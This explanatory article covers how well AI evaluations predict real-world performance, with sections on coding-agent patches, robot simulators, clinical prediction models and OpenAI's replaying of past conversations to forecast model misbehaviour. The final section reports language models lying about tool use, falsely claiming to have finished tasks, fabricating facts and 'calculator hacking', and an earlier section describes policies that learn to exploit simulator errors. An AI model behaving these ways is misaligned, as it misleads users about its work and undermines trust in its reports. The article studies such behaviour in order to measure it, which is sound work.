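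These results are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues found, because their models ranged from poor to excellent and differences of 2 points between copies hardly show on such a plot. A ranking is therefore more likely to hold after a shift when the models' scores on the ordinary test are far apart. When the scores are nearly level, they give little reason to prefer one model to another.

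Koopman warns that a software update can invalidate earlier experience. This applies even if the robot's makers retrain its kerb detector and change only the random seed. The new detector may get the same score on the ordinary test and still do worse on wet kerbs.

### One patch and two graders

The experiments so far changed the inputs. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, kept the inputs the same and changed the scoring criterion. It studied AI agents that write patches, which are code changes that fix a fault or add a feature.

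A common test for coding agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. An automated grader then runs two kinds of tests: those that should pass only after a correct fix, and those that should pass both before and after it. In real projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch (add it to the project's code). They also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure.

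METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first study, separate from SWE-bench Verified. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Its patches passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time, with an uncertainty of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the study is weak evidence of how often a passing patch is good enough. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do a whole task.

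In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Five AI models had written 296 of the patches, and 265 of those had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

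The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged, and the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

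Reweighting the problems would not close this gap, because both graders marked the same patches. Every density ratio is 1, so reweighting leaves the score unchanged. Converting automated scores into maintainers' scores requires a sample of patches marked both ways. If a model passes the tests on 60% of the problems and maintainers would accept half of the passing patches, it solves about 30% of the problems to their standard.

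The automated grader's scores also failed to reflect some differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and its successor, Claude 4 Opus, passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of the successor's patches. The additional passes were mostly patches that worked but were badly written. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

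METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them not to reject patches for missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

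An automated grader can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests supplied with a patch often check one particular solution and may reject others that work equally well. METR looked for this error by having maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 problems. They found a valid patch for only one of the problems, but the sample is small.

A developer can measure how often one project's maintainers accept patches from one agent that pass the tests. If the maintainers review 100 such patches and accept half, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, since 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) is 0.098.

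## Simulators checked against the real world

Testing a robot in new places is harder than scoring an image classifier on new pictures, because it requires a robot, access to the places and someone to supervise. Engineers therefore often use a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen. It can run thousands of trials overnight without risk of injury. A simulated pass is evidence about deployment only if the simulator has enough fidelity, meaning that it reproduces the features of the real world that affect the system's behaviour.

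### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Suppose the delivery robot's makers simulate braking on wet paving. A robot that moves at speed v and slows at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 2 metres per second, slowing by 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop.

Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which the makers can do without testing on real paving. The simulator moves the robot in small time steps. If it uses the speed at the start of each step, it calculates a stopping distance of 2.1 metres with steps of a tenth of a second and 2.01 metres with steps of a hundredth. The answer approaches 2 metres as the steps get shorter, so the arithmetic is sound.

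Validation means comparing the simulator's output with measurements. If a real robot takes 3 metres to stop on the city's wet stone and the simulator predicts a different distance, the simulator is using either the wrong equations or the wrong value for grip.

The makers also need to know how far off the stopping distance of 2 metres could be. If grip varies between slabs, so that the robot slows by 0.8 to 1.25 metres per second each second, it stops in 1.6 to 2.5 metres. With a kerb 2.2 metres ahead, the robot passes if it is judged on the 2-metre figure alone, but it would not stop in time on the slabs with the least grip.

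### Between and beyond the measured points

Validation covers only the conditions somebody measured. Suppose the simulator matches the real robot on wet stone at 5°C and at 15°C. Trusting it at 10°C requires only a small additional assumption. At −2°C the water is ice, but a simulator that contains only the equations for wet stone will still produce a stopping distance, with no warning that those equations no longer apply.

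Predictions between measured points are usually safer than predictions beyond them, but they assume that nothing unusual happens in between. A simulator that is right about stone when it is dry and in heavy rain may be wrong about the first drizzle, which can turn dust into a slippery film. When many conditions vary at once, most combinations are far from any measurement. Ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 combinations. To trust the simulator in the unmeasured ones, its makers need a reason to think that the same equations apply there.

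A simulator also doesn't remove the need for many real trips to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Suppose the robot completes 3 million simulated trips without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 1 in a million on its simulated failure rate. Its real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of trips on which it succeeds in the simulator but fails on the street. To bound that second rate, the makers have to drive real trips and reproduce each one in the simulator. If 3,000 such pairs contain no disagreement, the bound is 1 in 1,000, which 3,000 real trips without a failure would have given them without a simulator. A claim of 1 in a million would have to rest on what they know about the physics, because the number of simulated trips can't support it.

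Paired trials are more useful for estimating an average success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of them to correct the bias in a large number of simulated trials. Suppose the robot succeeds on 95% of 10,000 simulated trips. Its makers then run another 200 trips both in the simulator and on the street, and it succeeds on 94% in the simulator and 90% on the street. The simulator overestimates success by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 91%. If the two outcomes differ on 12 of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 from the 200 real trips alone. In the paper's experiments with robot arms, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. The correction applies only to the mix of conditions from which the pairs came.

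### Agreement in rates and agreement in order

Researchers can check a simulator against reality by testing whether its success rates equal the real ones, or whether systems that do better in simulation also do better in reality.

To measure how closely simulated scores track real ones, researchers usually report Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 if the simulated and real scores of several systems lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Suppose three robots succeed on 50%, 70% and 90% of real trips. A simulator that gives them 40%, 60% and 80% has a correlation of 1, though every score is 10 points too low. So does one that gives them 88%, 89% and 90%. Either simulator could be used to pick the best robot, but not to estimate how often the worst one fails on real trips.

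Rank correlation applies the same calculation to the systems' positions in the order. Swapping two neighbours affects it equally whether their real performance differs by a little or a lot, so many studies add a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. To compute it, researchers take each system's largest real performance gap with any other system that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these gaps over all the systems. If three robots really succeed on 50%, 70% and 72% of trips, swapping the best two gives a violation of 1.3 points, while reversing the whole order gives 21 points.

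A simulator can rank control programs correctly and still misestimate their success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), three control programs for a robot arm attempted two tasks in reality and in a simulated reconstruction. The simulator ranked them correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), by contrast, reports predicted success rates that differed from the real ones by only 2.41 points on average.

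### Robots that slid along walls

The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest, took place entirely in simulation. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked in *Sim2Real Predictivity* whether the contest's results would hold for a real robot. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and built a simulated copy. Nine navigation models then attempted the same five routes in each arrangement, three times in the room and three times in the copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

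All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in the real room than in simulation.

One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Models trained in the simulator had learned to slide around obstacles to shorten their paths. The scoring made this worse by measuring a slide as a straight line, even where that line ran through the wall.

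Kadian and colleagues switched off sliding and tried different amounts of random error in the simulated robot's movements. The best combination raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the path score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 5. Two models with real path scores of 0.74 and 0.58 had scored 0.81 and 0.80 in simulation under the contest's settings. Under the new settings, they scored 0.70 and 0.44.

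The researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings and measured the improvement on the same nine models and in the same room they had used to choose it, so other models might show a smaller gain. Switching off sliding is also justified independently, since real robots do stop at walls. The other setting is odder, because the simulator predicted best with no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as instructed. Adding movement error made the simulator more realistic in principle but a worse test, and Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error may not match reality.

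### Robot arms in simulated kitchens and generated videos

Most of the newer studies concern robot arms controlled by a policy, here a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated scenes from short video scans of real ones and uses a physics engine, which calculates motion and contact from equations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares scores in simulated tasks with results from RoboArena, a large collection of real trials. *H2RBench* (2026) tests methods for training robots partly on demonstrations by people.

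Other simulators are learned video models. Such a model takes the current camera images and the arm's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to these images, and the cycle repeats. *RoboWorld* (2026) runs policies for 30 seconds in this way and has a language model grade the videos. A video model has no explicit equations of motion for engineers to verify, so the case for trusting it depends almost entirely on validation.

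| Study | Comparison with real trials | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies in 6 scenes, 480 real trials | 0.9 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 752 real trials of picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *H2RBench* | 4 training methods on 4 tasks | 0.97 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies ranked by RoboArena | 0.99 |

With only a few policies, a simulator can produce a high correlation by luck. A simulator that ordered three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. With eight policies the chance is 1 in 40,320, so the RoboWorld result is much harder to dismiss as luck. As with image classifiers, a simulator can also preserve the order more easily when the policies' scores are far apart.

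Each study in the table also assesses its own simulator or benchmark. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators and found lower correlations, averaging 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. It used five policies, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the scene's lighting and appearance. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because each policy had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change, giving a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points.

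Jain and colleagues also tried two simulators built by others. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, nearly all their policies succeeded 90 to 95% of the time, though their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. A video model called Ctrl-World often generated false images when the arm touched objects, and it ranked policies in the wrong order even when their real scores were far apart.

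Some simulators underestimate absolute success rates and others overestimate them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's video model Veo with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. Veo ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly too high, and both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made the tasks too easy. Developers therefore have to measure their own simulator's error because no standard correction works for all simulators.

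Simulators often model contact poorly. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another, and the RoboWorld paper names sustained contact as a key challenge. Physics engines have trouble with soft objects, which is one reason Jain and colleagues do not recommend their simulator as a full replacement for real trials.

A faulty simulator can still show that a failure is possible, if someone then reproduces the failure in reality. In one video generated by Veo, a policy told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

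Predictions about places where nobody has run a robot are harder to check. RoboWorld used an image editor to turn pictures of ordinary scenes into spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and disaster sites. Scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.97 with RoboArena results, which the paper takes as a sign that the simulator could help assess policies before deployment in such places. But RoboArena's trials did not take place in spacecraft or mines, so the correlation shows only that policies which do well in ordinary rooms also do well in the edited videos. A simulator could produce the same figure if it changed the scenery but got everything else about a mine wrong.

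### Training and choosing systems inside the simulator

The sliding robots show why a simulator becomes a weaker test once developers have used it for training. Every simulator has errors, and some make the task easier. A system trained elsewhere would encounter these errors only by accident, but one trained in the simulator may encounter them thousands of times, and its training rewards it for exploiting them.

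Choosing between finished systems produces a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the delivery robot's makers have 100 versions of its software, each of which would succeed on 80% of real trips. The simulator's score for each version is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or between 92% and 93%. If the makers pick that version, they will expect it to succeed on about 92% of real trips, but it will succeed on only 80%. Running more simulated trips would not fix this, because the error comes from the simulator, not the sample size.

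Recht and colleagues found little evidence that years of choosing between models had made ImageNet a less reliable test. But ImageNet's pictures are real, whereas a model tested in a simulator can score well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics. Developers can guard against this by testing in a different simulator, which is unlikely to have the same errors, or by reserving some real trials that they don't use for training or selection.

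Briefly training a policy in a simulator can make the simulator a better test of a policy that learned from real images. Without this training, the policy may fail only because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues therefore trained their policies briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, which raised the correlation between simulated and real results. Training for too long lowered it again. In the comparison of three simulators, brief training raised the best simulator's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But with 20 demonstrations per task, the policies' sensitivity to different changes in simulation matched their real sensitivity less well than with no extra training. The researchers attribute this to the policies fitting the simulator too closely.

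With this method, the policy tested in simulation has had extra training, so it is not quite the same as the policy that will control the real robot unless the developers deploy the retrained version.

Developers can also tune a simulator to the policies they already have. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such a simulator may misrank a new policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a simulator error. A high correlation between simulated and real results for older policies is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator will rank a new kind of policy correctly.

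### Why realistic pictures are not enough

A simulator that looks real can still behave unrealistically, though people tend to trust it. Habitat's pictures came from scans of real rooms, but its robots slid along walls. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A video model that produces a perfectly still picture scores well on background stability, even though it ignores everything the robot does. Across entries to a public contest, models with more stable backgrounds tended to be worse at predicting the outcomes of real trials (a correlation of −0.45).

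Small errors also accumulate, because each generated segment becomes the starting point for the next. Ma and colleagues found that several models produced plausible images at first, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. They conclude that how well a video model responds to the robot's actions over a long run matters more than how realistic it looks over a short one.

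Their figures also contain evidence for the other side, since measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the models' quality as tests, the highest of any group. But part of this correlation comes from the scoring. Human judges gave each video 0 to 3 points, and a video with the right outcome earned 3 if it looked good and 2 if it looked bad. A model could therefore raise its score as a test by producing better pictures with the same predictions.

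Jain and colleagues removed textures from their simulated scenes and found that, after brief training in the simulator, the results still correlated fairly well with real-world results. So realistic images are not strictly necessary, though the most realistic version did best. In another experiment, they combined real movements with simulated images and traced most of the simulator's error to the images. Slight differences in lighting and missing shadows, which a person would hardly notice, changed how well the policies performed.

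Simulated images therefore need to affect the policy in the same way as real ones, and a person can't judge that by looking at them. A simulator needs accurate images of kerbs to test the delivery robot's kerb detector, but it could test the brakes without any images if it modelled grip accurately.

### Sensors and other drivers

Driving simulators have to reproduce a whole street, and some divide the work between systems. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* covers one example, OmniDreams, which generates the sensor data while a separate simulator handles traffic and physics. This division suggests validating each part separately, because each needs a different kind of measurement.

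Sensor data are hard to simulate because low sun on a wet road, dirt on a lens or a reflection from a lorry can each change what the car detects. But engineers can park a car on a test track, record its sensor data as many times as they want, and compare the recordings with simulated data for the same scene. They can also measure its braking distance repeatedly.

The reactions of other drivers are harder to check. The simplest method is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers do not react. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the car in the recording, the van behind it keeps to its recorded speed and hits it. Engineers can replace the recordings with simulated drivers, but then the result depends on how those drivers behave. If they all brake promptly, a car that cuts in sharply will look safe.

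Each encounter on a real road happens only once, so nobody can see how the same driver would have reacted to a different move. Engineers can compare the simulator with the road only on overall patterns, such as how often drivers brake hard after a car cuts in. On a track they can repeat the encounter, but the other driver is usually a colleague who knows what is coming. The difficulty of checking simulated reactions also limits accelerated searches for rare crashes, since a crash that depends on another driver's reaction is only as credible as the model of that driver.

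### The same attack in a different log

Developers often test language agents with simulated replies from tools such as an email server, and security engineers stage attacks on artificial networks. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that defend a network by reading its logs. It kept the attack the same and changed only the form of the data.

Their scenario was a ransomware attack with 11 events: five attack stages, three unrelated background events and three legitimate activities that resembled an attack. They wrote these events in three log formats and gave each version to two simple rule-based agents. Detection was the share of the five attack stages that an agent flagged. Grounding was the share for which it also identified the program responsible, or the machine if no program was involved.

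Both agents had perfect detection and grounding in the two formats that keep the facts about an event together. The third format, osquery, lists programs and their network connections in separate rows. One agent still detected all five stages, but its grounding fell from 1.00 to 0.60 because it could no longer tell which program was behind two of them. The other agent kept a perfect score by matching the rows on an identification number, so the osquery data still contained the necessary information.

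Judged by detection alone, the first agent would have seemed to work equally well in all three formats. The difference matters in practice because a defender has to know which program to shut down.

This study used 11 invented events and agents written for the experiment, so it demonstrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how often such losses occur. All three environments were artificial, so the study doesn't validate any of them against a real network. Barbieri and colleagues also ran a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, once in each format. It scored 1.00 on both measures in the first two formats and 0.20 on both in osquery, so it lost detection as well. A single run may not be typical, but a company that keeps its logs in such a format could repeat the comparison on its own records before it lets an agent shut anything down.

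## Live data from a related setting

If a similar system is already in use somewhere, engineers can test with its records of real users, weather and faults instead of simulating them. Suppose the delivery robot's makers already run a fleet in another city. They can feed the fleet's recordings to the new robot's kerb detector and count the mistakes. But the recordings come from a different place, time or version of the system, so the makers still need a reason to think that the difference doesn't affect the result.

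Medical researchers use one form of this, called external validation, when they test a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the medical records software company Epic Systems that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study, published in 2021, in which Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model against the university hospital's records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients.

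The researchers measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. A patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so doctors would have to examine about eight such patients to find one case.

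Epic and the Michigan researchers scored the model differently, and Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and treated the moment a doctor intervened as the start of the sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and ignored any score the model produced after a doctor had acted. At least part of the drop therefore came from the change in scoring criterion, as with METR's two graders, rather than from the move to a new hospital.

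The timing matters because the model's inputs included doctors' orders. Once a doctor has prescribed antibiotics, a high score is easy to produce and of little use. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the same model at other hospitals. A hospital that had read only one of these studies could have expected the developer's figures to hold or thought the model useless, depending on which study it read.

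Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It performed better than the first version at every site. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside researchers found similar or higher AUCs at most sites. To compare the sites, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

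| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory's data could not have shown how many fewer. The last column depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model. Oregon had a lower AUC than MetroHealth, but its alerts were right more often because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

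The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before their blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Records can also hide problems that arise before the model receives its input. Google trained a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system was 90% accurate in the laboratory. In Thailand, where patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a diagnosis, the system could deliver one in 10 minutes.

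Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the system needed better images than the clinics could always supply. Lighting varied between clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or had dark areas (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system labeled some of these "ungradable". Under the original study rules, patients with that result were sent to an eye specialist, so someone with healthy eyes might have to travel and miss a day's work. The researchers changed the rules so that specialists first looked at the photographs and the patient's records.

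Refusing to judge a blurred photograph may well be right, and it doesn't contradict the laboratory result. But a system that is right about 90% of the photographs it grades and refuses to grade a fifth of them would give a correct answer to 72% of patients. External validation on stored photographs would reveal this only if the clinic had kept the bad ones. Slow internet connections, which Engadget also mentions, would not show up in the photographs.

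The system could still be accurate in live use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, in which a deep-learning system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for poor eyesight or ungradable images. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those referrals were necessary.

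### Why validation expires

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can validate a medical prediction model once and for all, because patients and the way hospitals measure things both differ between places and change over time.

A model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays illustrates the second reason. Its AUC was 0.78 on ordinary test images. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, weight and history, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital details such as the type of scanner. Most of the model's apparent performance came from differences in patients and hospital procedures that might not exist at another hospital.

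EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated risk more as time passed. At the start of a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, had worsened. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so it was still about as good at ranking patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration is usually more vulnerable to changes of place and time than ranking is.

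The title of their article could apply to any forecast, since no amount of past success guarantees success in the next case. They accept that good results from tens of varied hospitals would still be "an important and reassuring finding". More usefully, they point out that it takes several validations to show how much performance varies. They describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65% as many patients died as the model predicted. The 95% prediction interval for a new group is a much better guide than that average for a hospital adopting the model. It ran from 23% to 189%, so the hospital might see less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or almost twice as many.

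Many models have never been tested on outside data. *From promise to practice*, a review of AI in abdominal radiology, found external validation in fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies. When researchers do validate models externally, the results are often mediocre. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions* tested breast cancer models on Dutch national data and found that 41 ranked patients well, but only 34 of those were also well calibrated.

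Local validation is the obvious remedy, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes growing calls to validate models at every site and then check them regularly. But validation needs enough patients to include at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, according to a rule of thumb cited by Van Calster and colleagues. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. A large hospital sees that many in weeks, but a small one may not in a year.

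*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examines this problem in a hospital network with one large site and two small ones. Models from the large site ranked patients slightly less well at the small sites and were moderately worse calibrated there. The small sites therefore had more need of a local correction, but they had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting a model.

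### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers of popular chatbots have no shortage of local data. They have millions of recent conversations from the service in which they will deploy the next model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presented a way to use them, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full method:

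1. Draw a random sample of messages from recent production traffic, the real requests that users send to the deployed model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Let the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had on the list.
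4. Fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows a given kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The candidate model gets the same request and earlier messages, and the grader checks whether it falsely claims to have looked it up. Because the sample is random, it contains common and rare requests in the proportions of the operational profile. A collection of hard prompts does not match those proportions, because developers chose the prompts for having caused trouble.

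Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

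The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some concern forbidden content, such as hate or advice on violence, and others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence, because researchers who already know the outcomes can adjust a method until it fits.

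Even for GPT-5.4, the team made only some of its forecasts before the release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The new forecasts came a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, but after the release, so OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model.

### How well the forecasts did

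The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. This is precise enough to distinguish a problem that affects 1 reply in 10,000 from one that affects 1 in 1,000, which is often what a developer needs to know before a release.

A simpler test is whether the forecast got the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's usual set of hard prompts, which covers only forbidden content. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the results were closer, with 20 correct for the replay (74%) and 16 for the hard prompts (59%).

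Three of the hard prompts' six mistakes involved extremist content. No model failed any prompt on that subject, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Thirteen cases are also a small sample.

The team's main hypothesis for GPT-5.4 failed. It had predicted that the replay would beat a very simple forecast, that every category would stay at the rate of the previous model. The replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as success). The scoring rule gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and two categories nearly cancelled each other out:

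| Category (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |

The replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which the simple forecast could not do because it assumes no change. For fabricated facts, the replay predicted that the rate would fall by more than half, but it rose, so the simple forecast would have been better.

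Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the important categories, but nobody knows before the release which ones they will be. Looking only at them also favours the replay, because a forecast of no change does badly wherever the change is large. The replay won in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less, and a developer who has to decide before the release has to consider both results.

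The evidence is less clear for a second hypothesis, that the replay would forecast rates better than the hard prompts. The forecasts made before the release showed no clear advantage for the replay (p = 0.13), while the revised forecasts showed a strong advantage (p = 0.006). The researchers then corrected a mistake in the figures for the hard prompts, which raised that p-value to 0.047. They do not treat this result as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

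The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. The simple forecast, GPT-5.2's rate of 11, was too low by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

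The same behaviour was also the method's best success at finding something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automatic search found it when they replayed that release, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew it existed when they ran the search.

### Errors from the environment and errors from the prompts

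A replay can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the model works under different conditions in the replay than in the real service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had users and then replayed it on its own conversations. This removes the difference in messages, so any remaining gap between the replay and the real rate must come from the environment. The total error is the product of the two:

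forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-conversation replay) × (own-conversation replay / real rate).

Suppose the true rate of a misbehaviour is 20 in 100,000 replies. Replaying the model on its own conversations gives a rate of 5 in 100,000, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 6. The environment lowers the rate by a factor of 4 and the older messages raise it by a factor of 1.2, so the forecast is 0.3 times the true rate. The two errors partly cancel here, but in other cases they add up.

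For GPT-5.4, the replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This somewhat surprised the researchers, and OpenAI lists changes in what users ask as a major concern about the method. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, and people probably asked them for similar things.

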